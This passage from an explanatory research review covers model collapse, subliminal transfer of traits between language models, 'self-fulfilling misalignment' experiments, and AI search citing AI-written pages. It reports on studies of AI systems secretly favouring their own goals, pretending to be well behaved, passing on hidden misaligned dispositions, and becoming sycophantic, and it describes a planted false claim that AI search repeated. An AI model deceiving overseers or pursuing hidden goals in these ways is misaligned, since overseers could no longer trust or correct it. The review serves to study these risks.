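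The obvious remedy, buying more human text, is expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write a model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, even at conservative wages. They also use the regression theory behind strong model collapse to estimate how much more data a developer would need if some of it were synthetic. To cut a model's error by a factor of ten, a developer starting with 1,000 observations would need 10,000 if the data were clean, but 100,000 if 10% were synthetic. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that this theory may be too pessimistic. The amount of extra data needed also depends on the assumed quality of the synthetic data, and the figures are not a forecast for languages such as Zulu or Welsh.

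The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did. That result alone doesn't show that training on model output is the cause. A chatbot could also give narrow answers because its developers trained it to be concise, or because it tends to produce the most likely wording.

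### What disappears first

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence about the order of losses. They treated model collapse as a case of iterated learning and tested LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those passages alone. They ran each condition five times for ten generations. All five of their predictions held, and the table shows the main results for LLaMA-2.

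| Prediction | Result without filtering |
|---|---|
| Rare sentence patterns disappear before common ones | After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety and the commonest quarter 88% |
| Irregular word forms become regular | The regular share of the English verb forms tested rose from 62% to 87% |
| Patterns that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | Context-dependent patterns lasted 4.2 generations on average, grammatical ones 8.7 |
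| Similar meanings take more similar forms at first, then less similar ones | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three, then fell to 0.31 |
| The distribution of word frequencies narrows | The exponent describing it fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

The first two results are easy to recognise in ordinary language. "Wrung" turned into "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular. If a rare form carries a distinction that speakers care about, making it regular would lose that distinction.

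Some of the five predictions test the theory better than others. The context-dependent patterns, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who left", tend to be rare, so part of the third result may repeat the first. The fifth result is ambiguous because a lower exponent means only that word frequencies have become more even, which is an indirect sign that rare words have vanished.

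Guo and colleagues emphasize the fourth most, since ordinary accounts of collapse predict a steady decline rather than a rise followed by a fall. The models could have caused the rise by cleaning up untidy starting text, so the researchers repeated the test with artificial text that was already perfectly regular. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. In both tests the later decline was much larger than the rise, and the decline is what matters for a shared body of text.

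Their design discards earlier text, so it shows the order in which things disappear better than how fast they would disappear on the web.

### Many models drawing on the same text

In practice, a model may train on text from dozens of other models rather than just one predecessor, and its own output may reach all of them. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes this with the mathematics of infectious disease, treating text collections and AI models as two populations. Contaminated models spread contamination to text collections, which pass it on to more models, while filtering and retraining allow both populations to recover.

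Contamination persists if the following number is above 1:

R₀ = √(β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)])

Here β_D and β_M are the monthly rates at which text collections and models become contaminated, γ_D and γ_M are the rates at which they recover, and μ_D and μ_M are the rates at which they go out of use. Wang's optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63.

In this model, R₀ is most sensitive to the rate at which people detect and remove synthetic text. The middle scenario assumes that detectors catch about 85% of such text and that 12% of platforms use them. If nothing else changed, about 94% of platforms would have to use them to bring R₀ down to 1. The 94% figure is a useful illustration, but the inputs are rough estimates, which Wang presents as scenarios rather than measurements. The model also counts a text collection as either contaminated or clean,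 although the harm surely depends on what the synthetic text contains.

Wang's experiments with GPT-2, an older language model, suggest that training on text from several models instead of one helps only a little. In chains trained entirely on synthetic text, it improved perplexity by about two points, a result barely distinguishable from chance. When half the text was real, the benefit disappeared. The share of synthetic text mattered more than the number of models that produced it.

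*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about networks of models. In its theory, instability starts in models that receive no information from any stable source, and it spreads to every model downstream of them. A model that trains only on synthetic text can stay stable if the model that wrote the text had a stable source itself. Since almost every commercial language model trains on a large amount of human writing, few are likely to be unstable in this sense. However, the theory implies that one model without a stable source could affect many others through a shared collection of text.

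*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) examines whether a model could, in principle, cope with seeing its own output again. In its setup, a generator sees an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language and knows only a set of candidate languages. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is both valid and new. In the "replay" version, an adversary may insert the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, into the stream.

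Replay does no harm if a fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate language. The generator can ignore anything that matches its own past output, as long as it limits what it produces at the start. If the number of examples may differ between languages, replay can prevent success for some infinite lists of candidates. If the generator only has to succeed eventually, replay doesn't prevent success for any such list, but it can for some collections too large to list. Replay is most damaging when the generator must commit to a whole language, because the adversary can then feed back any sentence from any language the generator has chosen before. Success can be impossible in this case even with a finite number of candidates.

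These proofs support the common practice of filtering out known model output, but they don't show that filtering preserves variety. A generator that had stopped producing rare sentences would still succeed in this game, as long as its remaining output was valid and new.

### How the largest models have fared

The most advanced models have kept getting better at tasks such as mathematics and programming while machine-written text has spread on the web, which suggests that this text is not yet ruining new models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* likewise notes a significant gap between the forecasts of collapse and developers' progress in training on synthetic data.

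This is strong evidence against a general collapse among frontier models so far. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of synthetic text, because the models might have improved even faster without it. Companies also choose and filter their data, so their results don't show what would happen to a developer who trained on whatever the web contained.

Progress in mathematics and programming is very weak evidence that a model has retained uncommon opinions and facts. Both fields have strict rules, and developers can check a proof or run a program. A model could become much better at both while forgetting a regional dialect or a minority view of a historical event, and its scores on those tasks would not reveal the loss.

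## Can training on model-written text pass on opinions and dispositions?

A model can pick up opinions and habits of behaviour from text that other models wrote. A model from any developer can learn a leaning that the text expresses openly, but a leaning hidden in text about something else passes mainly between copies of the same model. Most of the evidence comes from training sets that consist almost entirely of biased model output, so the effects on the open web are probably weaker.

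### Traits hidden in unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. In the usual experiment, researchers take two copies of one model, tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the rest, typically 10,000 replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. Teachers also passed on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended.

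Researchers have disagreed about whether this is a general effect or a quirk of one training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that LoRA isn't necessary. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while one whose training adjusted every parameter did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with many adjustable parameters and few examples can memorise the lists, but that when memorising is too hard, training favours a simple change that fits all the lists at once, such as a liking for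 cats.

An inherited preference can also disappear when the student model's instructions change. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves, with a standing instruction telling the student that it was ChatGPT. With that instruction, the student named the wolf in 98% of its answers. It did so in 13% of answers with no instruction, and in 1% with an instruction saying that it was Qwen.

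### Why the two models need a common base

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, but has not yet been adapted for a particular use. Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher and student started from the same parameters. Telling the teacher to love cats slightly changes which numbers it produces, and how they change depends on accidental connections among its parameters. The student has the same connections, so learning to produce those numbers also shifts it towards loving cats. In a model that started from different parameters, those numbers may have no connection to cats.

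*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account. It extracts from each model an internal direction that corresponds to a trait, then tests whether adding that direction makes trait-biased text easier to predict. Adding the direction helped most reliably when the same model had written the text.

Some transfer does occur between different models. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher biased toward cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined separately the things that two models can have in common. They used small Pythia models, all pretrained on the same text, and compared each student with control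 students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
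| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The large AI companies pretrain their own base models, so a trait hidden in text by ChatGPT should have little effect on Claude or Gemini. The same should be true of a later ChatGPT if OpenAI pretrains it from new starting parameters. The risk is greater among the many smaller developers who adapt the same freely available model, such as Llama or Qwen, and train on one another's output.

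Tang and colleagues found an exception when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of finished text. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Companies use this method to build small models from large ones, but web pages don't contain those probabilities, so preferences can spread this way within companies but not through shared text on the web.

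Dispositions pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes models passing on positive sentiment about Catholicism, the UK or Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text. At least part of this is probably ordinary learning from faint clues. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers in a dataset that was supposed to contain no trace of the teacher model's positive sentiment about Catholicism. When they regenerated the dataset and used a stricter filter, student models with the smallest add-on named Catholicism about half as often.

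All of these experiments used concentrated data, and dilution weakens the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) replaced part of a 10,000-example set with neutral numbers, and student models picked up less of the preference as the biased share fell. Feng and colleagues saw the same when they mixed clean answers into biased prose, and the smallest biased shares had no measurable effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that published demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. The web could contain that many from one popular model, but they would be mixed with text from people and many other models.

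### Social and political bias over several generations

A bias that is visible in the text can pass between models that don't share a base model. The theory of iterated learning predicts that a chain of learners will drift towards whatever its members already expect. Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They proved that repeated self-training strengthens a model's existing biases in every generation if the model learns from examples in its input roughly according to Bayes' rule. Their experiments placed examples in the input without changing the parameters. In later experiments with chains of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, Guo and colleagues did change the parameters, but they measured verb forms and sentence patterns, not opinions.

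*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested for social bias in a model trained repeatedly on its own writing. The researchers trained a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model then wrote a replacement set, and the researchers trained it on that set, repeating the process for five rounds. After each round, they measured the gap between men and women in how well the model identified their occupations.

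The score was 13.2 after training on the human biographies. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the score rose to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. When the model wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the score reached 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. Repeated training on the human biographies kept the score between about 11 and 13.

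Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general performance suffers. The first round with real openings fits this, because the gap widened while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 42%. The later rounds are harder to interpret. By the fifth, the MMLU score had fallen to 32% with real openings and, without them, to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The model was also getting worse at identifying occupations, so the fall in the gap to 13.5 doesn't show that the model became fairer. They also cite steadily improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may simply have become more predictable.

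Political text can become more neutral instead of drifting to one side. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes chains of models trained on political tweets, with each generation starting from one of four base models picked at random. The tweets stayed on political subjects, but a growing share were neutral. An average of left and right leanings could fail to show this change at all, even though readers would see fewer strong opinions.

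Keeping old data seems to limit the growth of bias, just as it limits model collapse. *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?* reports that preserving or accumulating earlier data effectively reduced the amplification of political bias in GPT-2. Bias and collapse also involved different sets of the network's internal units, so a developer could in principle fix one and still have the other. In all the chains where bias worsened, model output made up most or all of each new training set.

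### What models learn from text about AI

Many web pages discuss how AI systems behave or might behave, and AI agents now write some of them. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the hypothesis that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown will learn that AIs act this way, and then do the same.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of model-written documents that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

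They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered the scenarios in the first results column below but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
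|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The experiment that removed text about AI is the best guide to the web's present influence, because it compares a model that saw such text at its natural frequency with one that saw very little. The two differed by a substantial 14 to 18 points. However, the filter removed harmless discussion of AI as well as alarming stories, so the result doesn't show which kind caused the difference.

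The added documents made up only 1% of the training text, but there were roughly 2,800 of them for every scenario they covered. The good examples also worked on scenarios they didn't cover, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. The bad examples had no effect on those scenarios, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per version, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence.

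Models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote the added documents, and a newly pretrained model adopted the behaviour the documents described. Text that describes a disposition openly can therefore pass it from one developer's models to another's, which signals hidden in numbers mostly don't do.

### Does post-training remove inherited leanings?

After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage, called post-training, gives a chatbot most of its recognisable manner. It plausibly also overrides whatever the model picked up from the web, because a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and post-training selects one and reinforces it until the model behaves as the developers want.

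Post-training strongly affects how models behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with human participants in psychology experiments and finds that post-training moves the models away from human behaviour in every area studied. The shift is larger in newer generations of models. But if two models both shift in the same direction, they could still be as far apart as they were before.

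Tice and colleagues tested this by giving all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. They then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 after.

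The bad examples did not have the same lasting effect. The model that had read them throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training could more easily suppress bad behaviour that the model was already familiar with. When the researchers added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment survived post-training.

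A frontier company's post-training might remove more of the effect than the post-training in this experiment did. The safety examples here dealt mostly with dangerous requests and abusive language, while the scenarios were about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues also left out several methods that leading companies use, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

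How long a trait lasts also depends on the trait. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned a set of values from the start of pretraining. After post-training, further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material weakened these values, but the models still scored better than models that had learned them later. They were no better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Across all the models, the jailbreak success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

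There is also a limit to what post-training can correct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that if two dispositions lead to the same answers in every training conversation, post-training cannot favour one over the other, and pretraining may determine which one the model ends up with. The paper's example is the difference between a model that is well behaved and one that only pretends to be. The argument should apply equally to more ordinary leanings. A company that checks for partisan answers can train them away, but it is unlikely to test whether its model describes a certain drug a little too favourably.

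Post-training can introduce leanings from other models, because developers use models to write the example conversations and judge the answers. Hu and colleagues instructed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to be extremely sycophantic and had it score 740,000 existing pairs of answers. They then kept the 25,000 pairs that best fitted the instruction. Training on those pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to OLMo-2-1B. The researchers chose the trait on purpose, and an ordinary model used as a judge would have milder leanings. But the scoring model wrote none of the training text, so removing all model-written text from the data would not have prevented the transfer.

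## What happens when AI search retrieves AI-written pages?

If someone publishes a model's answer as a web page, AI search can later give the model that answer as a source. In simulations of this loop, a model's answers to open questions usually become nearly identical, often within a few rounds and without any retraining. The simulations add no new human writing, so they are a poor guide to how fast this would happen on the web.

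### How an answer becomes a source

A search engine first copies pages into an index, a database built for fast lookup, and often splits long pages into passages. When a question arrives, a ranking program quickly picks the most promising candidates, perhaps a hundred. Some ranking programs match words, and the standard formula for this, BM25, gives a page more credit for containing the rarer words in the question. Neural rankers instead convert the question and each page into lists of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results to get a score. Texts with similar meanings should score highly even if they have few words in common.

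A slower program called a re-ranker may then reorder the candidates. The software puts the top few passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer and cites some of them. A page can drop out at several points, and a systematic preference at any of them is a form of selection.

When a person or an agent publishes an AI search answer as a new page, later searches can retrieve that page instead of older ones. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* (2026) describes a test by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, who spent 20 minutes writing a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Germain planted it on purpose, so this was not drift, but it shows how quickly a new page can reach AI answers. The same article describes an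 accidental case in which the AI search engine Perplexity reported a Google update that never happened, citing AI-written posts on two marketing agencies' blogs.

If people or agents publish answers promptly, the loop could take only a few days. A three-day loop could run about 120 times in a year, while a training cycle might finish once.

### Do search rankings favour model-written text?

Some ranking programs place model-written text above human text that says the same thing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called this source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version Llama 2 had written, and almost always judged the two equally relevant.

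Dai and colleagues mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran searches on the mixture. On the scientific abstracts, a neural ranker called ANCE put a relevant rewrite first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant original first for 15.3%. BM25 put originals first more often (26.7%, compared with 21.0% for rewrites), perhaps because people wrote the queries and their wording was closer to that of the originals. But when a neural re-ranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, rewrites came first for 39.7% of queries and originals for 19.7%.

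An early explanation was that neural rankers overrate predictable text, which models tend to write. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) develops this idea. Two later studies attribute more of the effect to the examples developers use to train rankers, especially MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions paired with passages that people marked as relevant.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared the ranker Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO. On the scientific abstracts, it ranked originals first more often than rewrites before the training (27.7% to 22.7%), and rewrites first more often afterward (31.0% to 24.0%). They also measured how predictable each text was to the rankers' own networks, and found that predictability matched relevance only about as often as chance.

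Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 neural rankers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels tended to rank model-written text higher in all 70 ranker-collection combinations, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Three rankers trained without such labels did so in only 16 of 42 combinations. After Huang and colleagues trained those three on MS MARCO, they did so in 38 of 42.

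One proposed explanation is that the rankers learn a shortcut. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Model-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a ranker that learns to reward this style will also reward model-written text. But predictability correlated only very weakly with the rankers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so other features of style must matter too.

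Source bias therefore seems to be a side effect of training data that a search company could correct. Outsiders don't know how strong it is in commercial search engines. It does little harm if rewrites are as faithful as those in these experiments, since readers get the same information. It becomes dangerous when each rewrite changes the text a little, because a small ranking advantage then helps the changed version in every round.

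### The Spiral of Silence experiment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early simulation of the full loop in *Spiral of Silence*, using 200 factual questions from each of four datasets. Five language models first answered from memory, and the researchers added these answers to a searchable collection of human-written text. In each later round, a search program found texts for every question, the models wrote new answers from them, and the researchers added those answers to the collection.

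After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, partly because so many model-written texts had been added. If every round added five texts per question, as the first did, there were about 50 model-written texts on each question by the end, enough to fill the top 50 even without any bias in the ranking.

On two of the collections, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about 20% between the first round and the last, but the models' answers remained about as accurate as before. Nearly all the top results came to contain the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, while nearly none did for questions they answered wrongly, even where a correct text had ranked highly at first. After the early rounds, fewer than 1% of the questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

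The models were no worse off, but a person checking their sources would have been. In the first round, someone who doubted a wrong answer could often have found a correct text among the top results, but by the tenth round that text had usually dropped out of those results.

### Why accuracy fails as a warning sign

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), from the South Korean search company NAVER, found the same steadiness with newer models and real web pages. The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model that a content farm might use, then wrote 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of the original pages. The researchers told it to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to include distinctive keywords from the originals.

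Yu and colleagues added one AI-written article per question to the pool in each of 20 rounds, until two thirds of the pool was AI-written. In each round, they ranked the pool with either BM25 or a language model, and GPT-5-nano answered from the top ten results. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared each answer with the reference answer in MS MARCO.

| AI-written share of the pool | AI-written share of the top ten, BM25 | AI-written share of the top ten, language model ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model ranker |
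|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

By the end, about 80% of the search results were AI-written, as were 82% to 87% of the pages the model cited. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so tracking it alone would not have revealed this shift.

Accuracy held up largely because the new articles were more accurate than the original pages. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of the articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the pages, probably because an article that combines several pages is more likely to include the right answer than any one of them.

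The AI-written articles reduced the number of independent sources. At the start, the top ten results were ten separate web pages, but by the end about eight of the top ten were mixtures of those original pages. If five of the mixtures agree on a date, all five may have taken it from one original. A reader or agent that counts agreeing sources would become more confident without more evidence, and if the original was wrong, the error would look well supported.

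The accuracy test could not detect this, because it compares the answer with a single reference and ignores where the answer came from. It also misses the loss of a minority view or of a detail that the reference answer leaves out. A high score is still good for the person asking, but it is very weak evidence about the condition of the pool.

Yu and colleagues overstate their result somewhat when they say that nearly all the retrieved evidence became synthetic, since about two of the ten results were still original pages. With the language model ranker, the synthetic share also rose by only four points in the last ten rounds, though the number of synthetic articles doubled. BM25 ranked human text higher in the experiments by Dai and colleagues but ranked AI-written text higher here, most likely because GPT-5-nano was instructed to write articles that would rank well. The experiment therefore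 measures the success of search optimisation as well as any bias in the rankers.

A separate test used AI-written pages with deliberately false details. The language model ranker kept almost all of these pages out of the top ten. With BM25, they filled 19% of the top ten by the last round, but the answering model hardly ever cited them. Defences that work against false pages can thus be useless against accurate pages that only repeat what others have said.

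The loop in this experiment was also only partly closed, because GPT-5-nano wrote every article from the original human-era search results, never from an earlier round's answers. The text was always one step away from its sources, so the experiment shows how far the mix of sources can shift, but not how the content would change over many rounds.

### When a model retrieves its own answer

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested what happens when a model's answers are added to the pages it retrieves. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. The experiment started with 1,019 questions and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for them in January 2026. In each round, a model answered each question ten times from the available pages. The same model then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which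 became available as sources in the next round. It was told not to change the answer when writing them. Such an article is called a self-authored reference, because the model that retrieves it also wrote the answer it contains.

The simulations used three designs. In "Replace All", the AI's own articles replaced every source after each round. In "Replace One", one article replaced one of the original sources each round. In "Search", the design closest to real AI search, each new article joined a pool that still contained all the originals, and a search program chose the ten best-matching passages.

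Most of the questions asked for rankings or comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city. Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things. The rest were open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They counted these as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table shows results for the 158 questions on which they compared the three designs, using the version of GPT-5.2 that ran in ChatGPT.

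| Design | Rounds | Ranking questions collapsed, first round | Ranking questions collapsed, last round | Other questions collapsed, first round | Other questions collapsed, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 30 | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations, including 844 with the Search design, and 79.6% ended in collapse. Under Replace One, 69% to 80% of the runs with Gemini 3 Pro collapsed, depending on the type of question, as did 92% to 98% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answers did not collapse when they added no self-authored articles, so repeated questioning alone was not the cause.

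One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a site for live video, mostly of people playing games.) In the first round, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers named Kai Cenat, about half named xQc and two named Squeezie. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. All ten named xQc, and none named Ninja, whom the first answers had often mentioned.

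This resembles the end result of sampling drift. Streamers, games and businesses that appeared in few of the first answers were the most likely to disappear, but even those that appeared in all ten disappeared 7% to 10% of the time. Questions whose first answers named more things were somewhat less likely to collapse.

However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the speed. After one self-authored article replaced an original source, 23% of the ranking questions had already collapsed, compared with 29% after self-authored articles replaced all the sources.

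### Why does one article have so much influence?

The models cited self-authored articles far more often than other sources. Druck and Smith examined the second round of Replace One, when each ranking question had one self-authored article among its original sources. The model cited the self-authored articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the original sources that a detector classified as AI-written and 7.4% for the human-written ones.

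Some of this gap reflects quality, at least by GPT-5.2's scores. On a five-point scale, the self-authored articles scored 1.23 points higher for answering the question directly and 0.78 points higher for relevance. But even among sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38.2% of the self-authored articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that adjusted for eight quality scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-written added nothing.

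In these simulations, collapse depends on whether a page contains the model's own answer, not on whether a machine wrote it. A detector had classified about 40% of the original sources for the ranking questions as AI-written, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed before the first self-authored article arrived. The total share of AI-written text on the web is therefore a poor measure of this risk. An AI-written review based on a company's own product tests is not self-authored. If a blogger asks ChatGPT for the ten best films and then writes the article by hand, a detector would classify the article as human-written, though its content is ChatGPT's answer. Druck and Smith did not test hand-written articles of this kind, but they expect that these could also cause collapse.

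Druck and Smith interpret the gap as self-bias, a preference for the model's own answers or style, but their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. The self-authored article is the only source written to answer this exact question, and the model wrote it after reading all the others, so it may just be the most convenient summary available. Splitting sources into smaller passages reduced collapse, which suggests that having a complete answer in one place matters. To test this explanation, a different model could write an article from the same sources. If the first model cited that article just as often, self-preference would not be the cause. Druck and Smith list a test of this kind as future work.

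An older experiment, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), found little self-preference on factual questions. It gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 pairs of passages, some written by people and some paraphrased by a model. Asked to rate general quality, both models favoured the paraphrases. Asked how suitable a passage was for answering a question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, though LLaMA-2 still did, especially on one of the two datasets. When the models had to answer from two passages, neither showed an overall preference for its own text, and factual accuracy strongly affected which passage they used.

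The two results are compatible. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested paraphrases of human passages, which had the model's style but not its own answer, and found that models preferred passages closely matched to the question. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's choice of passages depends less on whether a passage has its style than on whether it directly states the answer the model would have given anyway. This conclusion is tentative because the models were developed three years apart and the questions were very different.

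### How much would fresh human writing help?

The biggest difference between these simulations and the web is that the simulations never add new human-written pages. In the Search design, the original sources stay available for all 30 rounds, but by the end self-authored articles greatly outnumber them. On the web, new reviews, lists and complaints would keep arriving for any subject that people still write about.

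Outside text limits random drift far more easily than it limits a bias. So if models cite their own answers several times as often as other sources, a small supply of human-written pages may not restore the lost variety. Because Druck and Smith did not vary this supply, we don't yet know how much would be enough.

Le's model gave one reason why that supply may shrink as people rely more on AI. *AI and the Collapse of the www*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives another, based on publishers' income. Publishers fund original pages partly with income from visitors, and an AI answer can satisfy readers without sending them to the page. If the AI company gives too little weight to the future supply of pages, it sends publishers too few visitors, and information that is costly to produce may no longer be worth publishing. This can happen even if every answer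 is accurate and every user behaves rationally. Fewer visits also give ordinary search engines less evidence about which pages are good, so their results get worse and more people turn to AI. The result is theoretical and depends on how much traffic AI answers divert.

Other features of the experiments call for caution. About three quarters of the simulations asked for rankings or comparisons, where small changes in the sources can easily change the answer. The researchers gave the sources directly to the models and did nothing to prevent collapse, while commercial systems may already remove near-duplicates or favour varied results. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in AI search and so benefits from concern about what AI systems cite. They have published their raw data, so others can check the results. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI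 content* (June 2026), reporting on an earlier version of the work, notes that the work doesn't prove that real AI search is collapsing.

### Different models can converge too

Competition between AI companies would be some protection if each model kept its own outlook. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, tested what happens when models from different companies read from and write to the same database. They used small models from Meta in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The database started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, split almost equally between positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the database and added one sentence about the future of Bitcoin.

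At first, the Llama model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, the DeepSeek model wrote about adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and the Mistral model mentioned regulation and central bank digital currencies. By the end, all three wrote almost the same sentence, listing mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base, regulatory decisions, market volatility and security concerns. The price and the company names no longer appeared. A measure of the distance between the models' answers fell from about 20 to about 5, and each model's repeated answers also became more alike.

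Wang and colleagues explain the convergence with a simpler system, in which each "model" is a set of weights on a few fixed possibilities. In every round, each set of weights moves towards the average of everything in the database. That average is the same for all of them, so the expected difference between any two shrinks to about 37% of its previous size each round. The derivation relies on approximations, but it makes intuitive sense that models that keep learning from the same pool tend to become alike.

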